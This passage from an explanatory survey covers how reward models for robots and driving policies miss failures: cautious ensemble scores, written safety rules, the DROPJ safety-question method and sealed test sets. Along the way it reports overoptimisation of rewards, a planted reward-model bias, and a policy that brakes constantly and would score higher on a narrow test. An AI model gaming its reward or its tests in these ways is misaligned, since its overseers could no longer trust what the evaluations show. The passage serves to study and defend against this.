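
If eight of ten reward models give a reply 1 and two give it 0, the mean is 0.8. At 1/β = 3, the cautious score is 0.48, and the simpler formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives a similar 0.53. At 1/β = 10, the cautious score is 0.16, but the simpler formula gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The simpler formula can therefore be too cautious when a few models disagree sharply with the rest.

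The paper is theoretical and includes no training run, so it reports no improvement to check. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which cautious ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but they also cite a finding that members of an ensemble can share faults.

Tian and colleagues are right that successes alone can't reveal the rate of false positives, as calibration shows. A reward model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the attempts to which it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. A model that always predicts success with certainty is perfectly calibrated on a test set that contains only successes. If 30% of attempts fail in use, the same model is wrong about every failure.

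However, a cautious score can be useful even if nobody knows the error rate. In the earlier example of a reward of 2 × progress + w × collision, the data contained no collisions and so gave no information about w. Suppose that before training the developer treats w as normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The comparisons leave this uncertainty unchanged. At 1/β = 3, the colliding run loses 1.5 points for uncertainty and scores 0.5, while the clean run scores 1.6, so the method avoids the collision.

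The result depends on the standard deviation the developer initially guesses. With a value of 0.5, the colliding run loses only 0.375 points and scores 1.625, still slightly more than the clean run. Data without collisions cannot show which value is right. The reward model must also represent collisions separately from familiar behaviour. If every member of an ensemble learned from successful recordings to reward a lid that moves towards the table, they may all give the lid-and-bowl collision a high score. Their variance would be close to zero, and so would the deduction. A related method, averaging the weights of several reward models, did not remove the planted bias towards "AI".

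The deduction must also be large enough to stop unsafe behaviour from becoming more common. In the earlier robot example, where unsafe near-successes scored 0.60, this took a deduction of 0.23 at 1/β = 3. If the other scores were certain, the reward models' scores for the unsafe behaviour would need a standard deviation of about 0.39. The models would have to disagree strongly, because the largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.60 is 0.49. The deduction also applies to harmless but unfamiliar behaviour, such as a better way to hold the lid.

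### Written rules and safety judgements

A developer who knows which failures the reward model misses can write rules against them. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, can express requirements such as "the lid must never touch the bowl" or "the car must stop before it enters the junction". A program can check these rules without any examples of failure, provided it has measurements of the relevant events.

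In the driving experiments by Chen and colleagues, supplementing rules with learned scores gave the best closed-loop driving score, which is some evidence for this approach. However, that score was only partly independent of the rules, and the loss of comfort shows that a rule can be correct and still leave the overall reward incomplete. Resetting unnamed objects before scoring worked for the simulated drawers, but it is also a rule with limited scope.

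In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask people directly about safety, because some requirements are easier to recognise than to write down. They tested their method, DROPJ, on a car-racing video game in which the car should stay off the grass. They first trained a world model, a network that predicts what the game will show next, on recordings of 600 games. A person then drove inside this learned simulator for about five minutes and deliberately made mistakes, which produced clips of unsafe driving without risk.

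The person next watched pairs of clips and answered up to three questions: is the first clip safe, is the second clip safe and, if both are, which is better? The answers set the target probability that the reward model should give to the first clip:

| Answers | Target |
|---|---|
| Only the first is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe, and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are safe and equally good, or neither is safe | 0.5 |
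| Both are safe, and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second is safe | 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points between the clips' scores. No finite gap reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the safe clip's score further above the unsafe clip's. The method also supplies the comparisons that Lin and Brown's theorem requires, because it always ranks a safe clip above an unsafe one, even if the car in the safe clip makes no progress.

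After 500 answers, the car drove on the grass significantly less with the extra questions than with ordinary preferences. It also scored lower in the game than with ordinary preferences that allowed ties, because it slowed down for corners. The extra questions added only about four minutes to an hour of labelling. The game counted the steps on grass, so the measurement did not depend on the reward model or the person's answers. But it covered the same hazard the person had been asked about. Kazantzidis and colleagues also compared the best version of each method over only ten drives each.

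The benefit depends on correct safety answers. The car still mostly stayed off the grass when the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, but the benefit disappeared when they changed more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip. Real labellers could easily make that many mistakes if the danger is hard to see.

DROPJ also needs failure data. The world model can show a car on the grass only because the car drove onto the grass in some of the 600 recorded games. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest recording mild versions of dangerous events, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. The questions also don't measure how severe a failure is, so a clip in which the car briefly touches the grass counts as just as bad as one in which it never leaves the grass.

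### Testing after the failures enter training

Every successful remedy makes the original evaluation less informative. Suppose an evaluation finds 20 of a policy's 100 kinds of failure and the developer trains those 20 away. The same evaluation will then find no failures, although 80 kinds remain. It can still confirm that the repair worked, but not how the policy handles situations that nobody has used for training.

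One answer is to withhold some cases from the start. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *CriticHack*, did this for driving policies in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained on demonstrations by a rule-based driver rather than on a learned reward, but their test design would work for either.

In one trial, researchers wanted to teach driving policies to cope with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, an event missing from the recorded drives. They inserted the pedestrian and the vehicle into reconstructions of real scenes, using 100 scenes for training, 20 for development and 20 for a sealed test. After each round of training, they used the failure rates on the development scenes to decide which version of the policy to keep and which situations needed more training data. They did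 not use the sealed scenes for these decisions.

Over five rounds, the share of collision-free plans on the sealed scenes rose from 26% to 58% for a policy called AutoVLA and from 39% to 77% for another, ReCogDrive. Because the researchers had inserted the pedestrians themselves, they could check for collisions without a reward model or an AI judge.

Each sealed case had a twin with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian, to check whether a policy had learned to brake all the time. When the researchers trained ReCogDrive without such twins, its collision-free rate reached 94%, compared with 75% after the same amount of training with them. But its progress score in the twin scenes was only 0.22, compared with 0.67. In a test that repeated only the original failures, the policy that braked for no reason would have scored higher.

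When AutoVLA drove the sealed scenes in closed loop, it hit the pedestrian in 36% of drives before the training that had improved its plans, and in 75% afterward. Two further rounds of training in closed loop reduced this to 12%. The open-loop test on the sealed scenes had missed the deterioration, so withholding the scenes was not enough.

The sealed scenes tested the same failure in new places. Training on pedestrians helped little with a different failure, at stop signs, which the policies had not yet been trained on. The original ReCogDrive never stopped correctly before the line, and the version trained on pedestrians did so 0.3% of the time. For AutoVLA, the rate rose from 10% to 22%.

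A test with a real car used new measurements and a new location, a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. The original ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five trials, the version trained in open loop in four, and the version with additional closed-loop training in two, even though this last version had done best in simulation. Five trials are too few to rank the versions, but the results cast doubt on the simulator's ranking.

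A withheld test also becomes less useful with repeated use. If a developer looks at the results, changes the training and tests again, the withheld scenes start to become a second development set. Keeping the test items private, as Gray Swan does, doesn't fully prevent this, because a developer can still choose between models by their published scores. Evaluators therefore need to keep adding new cases. They can also withhold an entire type of failure. With Zhao and colleagues' labels, a robot developer could train the reward model without any recordings of spills, for example, and then check whether the trained policy spills more.
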